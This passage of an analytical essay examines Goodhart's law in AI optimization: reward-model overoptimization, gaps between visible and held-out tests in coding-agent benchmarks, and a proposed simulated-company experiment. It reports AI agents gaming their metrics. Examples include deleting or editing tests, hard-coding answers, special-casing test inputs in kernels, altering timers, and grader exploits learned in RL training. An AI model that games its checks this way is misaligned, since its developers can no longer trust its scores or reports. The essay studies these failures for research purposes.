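| The agent reads the verifier or the answer key | None until the agent uses it, then causal | The agent opens it despite a ban or hides that it did |
| The agent deletes or weakens a valid test | Causal (metric manipulation) | The agent reports the test as intact |
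| The agent changes a timer or the scoring code | Causal (metric manipulation) | The agent switches methods when someone blocks the first |
| A solution meets the letter of a specification but not its intent | Undetermined without the history of the run | The agent states the intent correctly and ignores it |

Whether an agent was working against the developer should change how the developer responds. If the agent deleted a test because it misunderstood the task, the developer can restore the test and clarify the instructions. If it was pursuing its score against the developer's wishes, it may look for a way around the restored test too, so the developer also needs a check that the agent can't reach or predict. Even a secret check may not deter an agent from trying. In July, the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get around a check that they had only imagined.

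## Looking for extremal effects in training and search

Edited tests and stored answers are cases of causal Goodhart, and luck partly explains why the results a search loop selects fall short of their scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to detect, so the evidence for it has to come from how performance on the true goal changes as selection gets stronger.

### An operational test

A result is evidence of an extremal effect if the goal rises and then falls as selection increases, while the proxy keeps rising, and if the agent cannot tamper with the proxy. Tampering includes copying the expected answers and editing the tests.

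Researchers already use parts of this test. Wahi treats a proxy that rises while the goal falls as a signal of over-optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines a "hacking threshold" as the selection strength beyond which the goal falls while the proxy still rises. Neither criterion depends on what caused the fall, so both cover more than extremal effects.

The initial rise matters because a fall from the start suggests that the proxy is wrong about ordinary outputs. A gap between proxy and goal is not enough evidence without the later fall, because the gap may be harmless. Wahi points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it never lowers the goal.

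If tampering is possible, causal Goodhart can produce the same curve. Suppose, in the earlier example where quality and noise both have a variance of 1, that the agent edits the tests in one attempt in 1,000, and that these attempts get a perfect score but are only of average quality. The highest-scoring of 10 attempts is then 1.08 above average in quality, and the highest-scoring of 100 is 1.60 above. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is only 0.84 above, because more often than not at least one of the 1,000 attempts has edited tests.

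Heavy-tailed errors can also make the curve fall, as in the Student's t example, where the relation between goal and proxy was the same everywhere. If the error is fresh noise, such as a timing fluctuation, scoring the winner again reveals it. Rescoring doesn't help with a learned scoring model, which gives the same output the same score every time. Researchers can instead measure the errors on ordinary outputs and check whether their tails are heavy enough to predict the fall. They can also check whether the winners differ in kind from ordinary outputs, for instance by being far longer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) extends the analysis of tails from choosing outputs to training whole models. The tails are harder to estimate in training because the distribution also depends on the training algorithm and the model's architecture.

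A fall in the goal's value may also be temporary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* contains a theorem that, as n grows in best-of-n, the goal's average value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, whatever the goal is. The theorem needs further conditions, as a counterexample shows. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The output with the highest proxy score is worth 0.40 on average with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000. An experiment that stopped at 50 draws would miss the recovery.

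### A curve that turns down

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022, using now very old GPT-3 models. The models wrote single answers to text prompts, so the experiment tested language models but not agents. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the goal. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

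For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain over unselected answers, in standard deviations of the gold score, and KL is the divergence from the starting model. α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. They found a similar curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

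The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The number of candidates needed to reach it depends heavily on β. For a hypothetical proxy with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 3, a KL divergence of 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 candidates. If β is 0.2 instead, the peak is at d = 1.5, or 2.25 nats, which takes about 25.

| Candidates | Goal gain with β = 0.1 | Goal gain with β = 0.2 |
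|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 22,000 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.87 | −0.42 |

Doubling β cuts the safe number of candidates by a factor of nearly 900. With 22,000 candidates, the goal peaks under the better proxy, while under the worse one it is no higher than for a random answer. A poor proxy can therefore fail under weak pressure. With the better proxy, an experiment can easily miss the effect. The goal is still rising at 1,000 candidates, and even at a million it is only 0.03 below its peak.

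Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional effects, and β mostly to extremal ones. They argue partly by elimination. With normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold score, so a falling gold score requires either a different kind of noise or another form of Goodhart's law. They expect the extremal form because optimization moves the answers away from those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that favours long answers may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

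The experiment passes the operational test because the models could only write text and the researchers judged them too weak to manipulate the proxy. The extremal reading of β is less certain because nobody measured the tails of these proxies' errors. Kwa and colleagues later found no clear heavy tails in the scores of two other reward models, which makes the noise explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

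Researchers can use the reinforcement-learning formula for a further check by splitting the optimization into k equal stages and retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons between stages. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, this should raise the final gold score by βd log k without changing the α term. Retraining should therefore shrink an extremal shortfall, because the proxy learns about the unusual answers, but not a regressional one.

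More capable writing models did not make the problem worse. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter model reached their best gold score at almost the same KL as answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence against the idea that a stronger model automatically exploits a proxy more.

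### Follow-ups since 2025

How much selection a proxy can support depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in the goal can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the goal, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more selection can't raise this limit.

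This explains why the gains stop, but not why the goal value would fall. The ideal proxy in the model scores each answer at its expected goal value, given the comparisons. The selected answers are then as good on average as their scores, so more selection can't make them worse. The goal value can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers it ranks highest.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and selection went up to best-of-8,192. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, growth in line with log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The experiment supports the finding that extra data slowly increases the room for selection, but it doesn't show what kind of error lies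 beyond the peak.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) comes closer to identifying the error. It uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers can check the goal directly. When a reward model picks the best of n solutions, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any solution that looks unfamiliar, and with this penalty accuracy keeps improving as n grows. The result passes the test because selection alone produced the original fall, and the penalty's success suggests that unfamiliar solutions caused that fall. However, the penalty might also remove some heavy-tailed errors, so it doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

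The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way at high KL.

### Why a goal can turn around

The clearest account of the turning point comes from much simpler systems. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They described each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The lists for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a list, so the goal and the proxy each correspond to a direction in the same space.

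Training that raises the proxy as fast as possible first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the goal's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the goal rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the goal.

In a two-dimensional example, let x be the work in a database that goes into single features and y the work that goes into combining them, both relative to the starting program. The visible score is x, and the goal is 0.6x + 0.8y. The available time limits 2x + y to 2, and y can't fall below −1. Raising the visible score first moves the program from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the goal rises from 0 to 0.6. After that, each unit of x lowers y by two units, so the goal gains 0.6 from x and loses 1.6 from y. At the corner, (1.5, −1), the visible score is 1.5 and the goal has fallen to 0.1.

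The boundary here corresponds to the circle in Garrabrant's illustration of the extremal form. The goal and the proxy increase together while the agent can improve both, but they diverge when improving one requires worsening the other.

Karwowski and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of 30,400 runs with different worlds, goals, proxies and settings. The fall was less likely when the two directions were close together. It was more likely with more optimization, because the path turns further from the proxy's direction each time it meets a new face. These runs pass the operational test more cleanly than any experiment with language models, since the agents couldn't tamper with anything and the researchers computed both rewards exactly. But the 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it doesn't indicate how often coding agents would show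 the effect.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the true goal lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy's direction. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it is designed for the worst possible goal within that angle. Nobody can compute the shape of the set of possible policies for a language-model agent, and a developer would have to guess θ.

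### *SpecBench*: a gap, but is there a fall?

Coding agents can write to files and run programs, which makes the no-tampering condition harder to meet. *SpecBench* offers the most relevant evidence because it measures pass rates on both visible and held-out tests for the same 30 tasks. Zhao and colleagues published it in May 2026 and tested agents such as Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Several models have since surpassed these.

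The agents ran in three outer search loops. Linear revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program but returns the version with the highest score on the visible tests. AIDE explores several branches and expands the highest-scoring program. Nearly all combinations of agent and loop came close to passing every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely.

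If selection by visible score caused the gap, Linear should have a smaller gap than Autoresearch and AIDE. With Claude Code, all three had gaps of about 43 to 48 points. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap, and with the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE did. The results show no consistent effect of selection.

The gap grew with the size of the task. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on those with more than 25,000. This doesn't settle whether there is an extremal effect either, because a longer task isn't the same as stronger selection on a given task. The trend with capability is evidence against an extremal effect. Nearly all models had visible scores close to the maximum, but more capable models had higher held-out scores, so performance on the goal improved with the ability to optimize.

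The best place to look is the record of each search. The typical gap between the visible and held-out pass rates never disappeared as the search went on, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grew. A growing gap could mean that the software got worse, or only that it improved more slowly than its visible score. If the visible pass rate goes from 85% to 97% and the held-out rate from 65% to 70%, the gap grows from 20 to 27 points although the software is better. A growing gap proves that the held-out rate is falling only when the visible rate has stopped rising. Zhao and colleagues plot the gap at each step, not the two rates, so their curves show that the held-out rate lags behind the visible rate but not whether it also falls.

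In one search, AIDE replaced Codex's real C compiler with a table of stored outputs, and the visible score rose while performance on the actual goal clearly fell. An extremal effect would produce the same pattern, but this case doesn't qualify as one because the agent had copied the expected outputs.

The visible tests can also saturate. Once several programs pass all of them, further search adds no selection pressure, so an extremal effect that needed more would never appear. Effects are also harder to detect when a test suite is small. The SQL database has only 11 held-out tests, so one test moves its score by 9 points.

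### How much of the gap is incomplete work?

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures came from features that did not work together or from edge cases the agent had missed. Such a program may simply be unfinished, and the agent may have stopped because the visible tests gave it no reason to continue.

To test this, the researchers added visible tests that combine features. The average gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do much of the missing work once they had tests for it. But the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it hardly changed. The missing work on those tasks may be too hard for the agents, even with tests for it.

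Incomplete test coverage can produce a sizeable gap between visible and held-out scores without any selection on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues ran their C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier, under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used to develop the compiler had covered only valid programs. Autonomous agents using AIDE had a median gap of 55 points on this task, so incomplete coverage doesn't explain all of their gap.

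*Building to the Test* (2026) separates unfinished work from gaming by varying whether agents can see the check. Two agents wrote genuine but incomplete software libraries when they couldn't see it. When they could, they scored almost perfectly, but they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the requested library unused or missing. The same comparison on *SpecBench*'s tasks would show how much of the gap between visible and held-out test scores predates any optimization. If agents that never saw the visible tests did just as well on the held-out ones as agents that had, the gap would mostly reflect unfinished work. If they did better, seeing the tests would have harmed the software, though the cause could still be an intervention.

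### Long searches in which the goal lags

Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* includes an earlier study in which agents searched for up to 100 steps for ways to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the goal was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a gain on the proxy exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. This gap can widen while the number of real gains stays constant, so it isn't evidence that performance on the goal fell. Some of the agents' shortcuts also resemble tampering, such as switching off a calculation that training needs.

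In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32. The proxy was the error on six models available to the agent, which fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 over 34 candidate methods. The goal was measured by the error on a seventh, hidden model, which went from 3.90 to 4.00. A change of 0.1 points on a single model is too small to show that the predictions got worse, and they had not improved earlier in the search. The agent also had the six models' results, so it could fit its methods to them directly.

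In other searches, the goal improves less than the proxy does. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested models that coding agents had tuned on data from 2006 and found that about a third of the gain remained on data from 2007. The starting code did slightly better on the 2007 data than on the 2006 data, so the later data was not simply harder. Some agents had broken the rules by training on the evaluation labels, which made their evaluation scores unreliable. Their models still did better on the 2007 data than those of agents that followed the rules, possibly because the extra training data was more recent.

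Performance on the goal can also improve a great deal. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), twelve unattended runs built programs to find and divide passages in recordings of Quran recitation. After a one-hour search, the best program did about ten times better on held-out data than the system it replaced. None of these searches passes the test for an extremal effect, though their range of optimization was limited. The paper also warns that a comparison based only on the score would favour whichever agent was more willing to game it.

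### Training against a leaky grader

Reinforcement learning applies more optimization pressure than most searches. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tracked both the proxy and the goal as they trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult programming-contest problems for 500 steps. The reward came mostly from a lenient grader that ran each submission inside the testing software. A submission could pass by ending the test early with a signal of success, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a file that reports failed tests as passed. A strict grader, which did not affect the reward, ran the program separately and compared its output with the expected text.

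In one setting, the prompt described all three tricks. The lenient pass rate rose during training while the strict rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. In the other setting, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the models had already been trained on invented documents about the testing software. The lenient rate again rose well above the strict rate, and the three tricks explained most of the difference.

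The training method helps explain how the tricks spread. For each problem, the models in the first setting wrote 16 answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If no honest answer passed, a single successful trick would score above the average and be reinforced. If 1% of answers contained a successful trick, about 15% of groups would include at least one. The models could therefore learn to cheat without a long search for each exploit.

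This study fails the operational test even though the proxy diverged widely from the goal. Tampering was possible and accounts for almost all the passes in the first setting. The strict pass rate also didn't rise and then fall, but on problems this hard it started low and could not fall much. It is also an imperfect measure of the goal. In the second setting, the two Qwen models passed the strict grader on some problems, but mainly by hard-coding the test cases, which the grader couldn't detect.

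To look for an extremal effect in the same models, researchers would have to reward them using the strict grader, keep the test cases out of the prompt and choose problems the models can already solve some of the time. They would measure the goal with a larger set of hidden tests. If the hidden pass rate peaked and fell while the strict pass rate kept climbing, the three tricks and stored answers would be unlikely explanations.

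## Can the strong extremal form be observed yet?

Classical alignment theory predicts something much worse than a held-out pass rate that lags or a reward-model curve that turns down. In the strong extremal form, a powerful optimizer reaches extreme states in which the proxy is very high and the goal is badly damaged. None of the agent studies described so far contains a clear case. People who expect the strong form can explain its absence with a short argument:

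1. Severe damage requires states far from ordinary ones.
2. To reach such states, an agent needs powerful search and wide freedom of action.
3. Present agents lack at least one of these.
4. The absence of the strong form so far is therefore only weak evidence against it.

The lack of a genuine case so far is weak evidence against the prediction, and how weak depends on how likely today's agents were to produce one. Suppose someone gives the prediction a 50% chance of being true. If researchers would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a case by now were the prediction true, seeing none lowers its probability to 49%. If they would have had a 50% chance, it falls to 33%. Supporters could also excuse the prediction forever by saying that current agents are too weak, unless they say beforehand how powerful an agent would have to be.

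### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives formal support for the premise about severe damage. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. Raising any feature increases the person's utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so once the resource runs out, raising one feature means lowering another. Each feature has a minimum value.

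If the robot's optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resource to increase the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility eventually drops below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. The proof assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimizes.

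Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, the total rises to 20 when all four features are 5, then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

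The damage is mild because the omitted features cannot fall below zero. To see the effect of a lower floor, let x be a database's speed and y its reliability, both measured relative to a balanced design where x = y = 0. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and limited effort means that eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2.

| Floor on reliability | Highest possible speed | Goal at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
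| −3 | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

When the floor on reliability drops from −3 to −10, reliability falls by 7 units and speed rises by only 0.03, so a developer who watched the speed would hardly notice the difference. Severe damage does require an extreme state in this example, but only reliability, the omitted feature, is extreme.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model seems to rule out efficiency gains and mutually beneficial deals. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to a bed without losing anything. Another commenter replied that increasing utility always requires giving something up in practice, but later agreed that this is a different assumption from the one the first commenter criticized.

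The criticism applies only once the resource has run out. In the formal model, some of the resource can be unused at the start, and the robot can then raise the proxy without lowering anything else. The theorem is about optimization that continues indefinitely, so spare resources delay the damage without preventing it. But the delay could be very long, and the theorem doesn't quantify it.

When language models write fast kernels for graphics chips, the kernels sometimes save memory and sometimes use more. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a benchmark that had scored kernels for speed and ignored their memory use. The best model, GPT-5.5, saved memory on 82% of single-operation problems, but on only 36% of problems that involved a complete AI model. On the complete-model problems, its kernels used on average about 14% more memory than the standard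 software. This increase is modest, and so was the selection pressure, since the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel out of five.

Language models also differ from the robot in the theorem, which is connected to the person's preferences only through the proxy. A language model has learned from human work, so it may write reliable code even if nobody asks for reliability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot that holds the omitted features constant can increase a suitable proxy without doing harm. A model's learned tendencies may offer some of the same protection until training or selection moves it far from its starting point.

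Agents can also do serious harm in ordinary states, as the agent in Gray Swan's test did when it deleted another team's file. Such cases fall outside the strong extremal form, so the absence of that form wouldn't show that agents are safe.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't know in advance where optimization turns harmful. That point depends on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of the goal, and developers of general-purpose AI can't work out either tail because they can't write the goal as a formula. The error can also grow along any dimension that the proxy doesn't constrain. The paper therefore treats the harmful case as a plausible default and calls for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

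The argument is strongest for broad goals such as satisfying human preferences. For a narrower goal, developers may be able to measure samples without having a formula. Gao and colleagues' curve held well beyond the data they had fitted it to, but it could still change suddenly further on. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the proxy may show no breakdown under weak optimization and then fail with little or no warning.

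The paper is less convincing when it argues from ignorance that harm is the default. Its theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which family applies doesn't make the harmful ones likely. The proposed limit has a similar problem, because a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a given limit lies below it. If the paper is right, good results so far are little help in predicting what stronger optimization would do. But they also don't suggest that the breaking point is near.

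### Bounded and open-ended proxies

The kind of proxy determines how much pressure a search can apply. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a search can't use it to choose among programs that pass every test. Program speed and profit have no such cap, so a search can keep trying to improve them.

An open-ended scale doesn't mean that the honest results are open-ended. A kernel has to carry out its calculations and move its data, and a chip can do both only so fast. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculate a minimum running time for each problem:

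minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second)

Suppose a kernel's calculations need at least 1 millisecond and moving the data needs at least 0.5. The kernel then can't finish in less than 1 millisecond. If the standard software takes 3 milliseconds, the largest real speedup is 3, and a reported speedup of 300 almost certainly comes from a fault. Lin and colleagues treat any result below the minimum time as a reason to inspect the kernel and recheck how the minimum was calculated. The minimum can be too high because it is based on the size of the data and not the values, so it doesn't account for legitimate savings from repeated values.

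Profit is a better candidate for the strong form. It can usually rise far above ordinary values, and an agent that runs a business can affect many things that the accounts leave out, such as worker safety or the honesty of advertising. An agent that writes kernels has much less freedom. At worst it delivers a bad kernel, so the harm is fairly limited unless somebody uses it for something important.

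One objection to the premise about powerful search is that simple systems can do harm if they have enough reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to content rankings that optimize engagement and contribute to misinformation, addiction and polarization. No step in such a ranking requires clever planning, but many small adjustments can add up to strong optimization, and the system acts on millions of people. The example suggests that freedom of action may matter more than the intelligence of the search, but it doesn't show that a system with little of either can do this kind of harm.

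### Were the extreme speedups real?

Some of the most extreme proxy values reported for language models come from kernel-writing tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The original test inputs contained no negative numbers. The kernel checked whether the data had the size used in the test and, if so, returned them unchanged. It scored a 374-fold speedup.

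In this case the timer was accurate, but the correctness check was faulty. Negative inputs expose the error immediately. The kernel recognized the test's configuration and skipped the work, which makes this special-casing, a causal failure, although one could call it extremal because passing the check no longer indicates correctness when inputs are negative.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger measured speedup, 93,862 times. The researchers told an agent to look for exploits and let it read the scoring code. The score was the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's, so the agent raised it by making the reference program do needless work. Agents that couldn't read the code never found this trick in 49 attempts at the same task.

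Reinforcement learning can also find such faults. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 trained kernels moved work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer didn't measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall.

Even moderate speedups can come from poor measurement. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.43 under the original rules of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined, but 0.88 under their corrected rules, meaning its kernels were slower on average than the standard software. One correction was to run the standard software with a hardware feature that any user can turn on. On problems that chain several operations, this alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and hidden tests reduced it further to 0.85.

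Lin and colleagues ran something close to an evolutionary search. Several agents worked on each kernel, and agents in the next round could build on any valid solution from the round before. The researchers flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels did work that the timer didn't measure, some returned a stored result from an earlier run, and some altered the timing functions. Agents also found loopholes in the wording of some problems, which the researchers then removed from the benchmark.

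Evolutionary search can spread such faults because it builds on whatever scores highest, so later variants can inherit a timing error. Lin and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only solutions that passed their checks.

None of these cases shows the strong form, because faulty measurement or a weak comparison explains the large numbers. They suggest another reason why nobody has seen the strong form in this field. If legitimate work can make a kernel 3 times faster and a measurement fault can make it look 300 times faster, a search for the highest score will probably find the fault before it reaches any extreme but legitimate design.

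Extreme scores can be a sign of a weak optimizer. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write kernels, a smaller model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. As with the tricks in Hu and colleagues' study, training reinforced this copying, probably because no legitimate attempt earned a reward. The researchers switched to a more capable model to prevent this, but that model still took some shortcuts.

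### Are late-2026 agents still weak?

The premise that present agents are too weak was more plausible a year or two ago. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve to the model's results (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the task length had doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the new one, which adds much longer tasks.

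A long horizon shows that a model can complete long tasks, not that it pushes a proxy to extreme values. Models are also weaker where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Models have nonetheless improved at this work within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

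Agents also have more freedom of action than a kernel writer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. Summarizing its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that capabilities have recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

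Large teams of agents have more search power. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated for several days. However, they were trying to pass a test, which is a bounded proxy.

The best agents are therefore no longer weak at searching or acting. We still lack a test that combines strong search, an open-ended proxy and wide freedom to act with a scorer that the agent can't fool. Some commercial agents may already work under the first three conditions, but their owners would need an independent measure of the goal to notice the strong form. The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that today's agents can't exhibit it, mainly because researchers have hardly looked for it under suitable conditions.

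### An experiment with a simulated company

Researchers could create those conditions safely in a simulation with no connection to real money, customers or networks. Agents would write programs to run a delivery company for ten simulated years, and the proxy would be total profit. Profit would have no fixed cap, because the company could reinvest its earnings and grow. The goal would also include worker safety, service quality, vehicle condition and the company's ability to survive a bad year. One team would build the simulator and another would set the weights in the goal without seeing the simulator's code, so that nobody could design the experiment to produce a collapse.

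To remove opportunities for tampering, each program would receive only daily business figures and return only decisions, and the scorer would run on a separate machine. Before the experiment, researchers could use the hacker-fixer loop designed by Zhong and colleagues, in which one agent attacks the scorer, another repairs it and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. The loop reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on a kernel benchmark, but only from 50% to 39% on a set of command-line tasks, so it would not be enough by itself.

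Researchers would rerun the winning programs in a second simulator, written independently from the same specification. If a program's profit vanished there, it probably came from a bug in the first simulator. If the profit remained and the goal was still badly damaged, the program would be a genuine extreme solution. They would also rerun every winner with new random events to remove the effect of luck.

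To vary the pressure, the researchers would generate 100,000 programs and measure the average profit and goal value of the best of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. This range covers four orders of magnitude, or about 13 bits. A search that builds on earlier winners could apply much more pressure. Half of the programs would control only prices and routes, and the other half would also control wages, maintenance, contracts and cash reserves. The researchers would repeat the experiment with different floors on the omitted features and with models of different ability.

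They would also have to define "badly damaged" in advance, for instance as a goal value well below that of the average unselected program.

| Result | What it would mean for the strong form |
|---|---|
| At high pressure, the goal falls far below the unselected average, and the profit survives in the second simulator | Supports it, especially if the fall is deeper with wide freedom and low floors |
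| The goal peaks and then slips slightly | Supports a mild extremal effect but counts against the strong form at these pressures |
| The goal rises or levels off at every pressure, even with wide freedom and low floors | Counts against it |
| More capable models do less damage at the same profit | Counts against the idea that capability itself makes the damage worse |
| The goal falls as soon as there are ten candidates | Neutral, because the proxy is probably wrong about ordinary programs |
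| The goal falls, but the profit vanishes in the second simulator | Neutral, because the measurement was faulty |

A single negative result would not refute the prediction, because a simulator contains only the features its builders thought of. Negative results from several independent simulators would be harder to dismiss. A supporter could still reply that the agents were too weak, but would then need to say how much optimization pressure should make performance on the goal start to fall.
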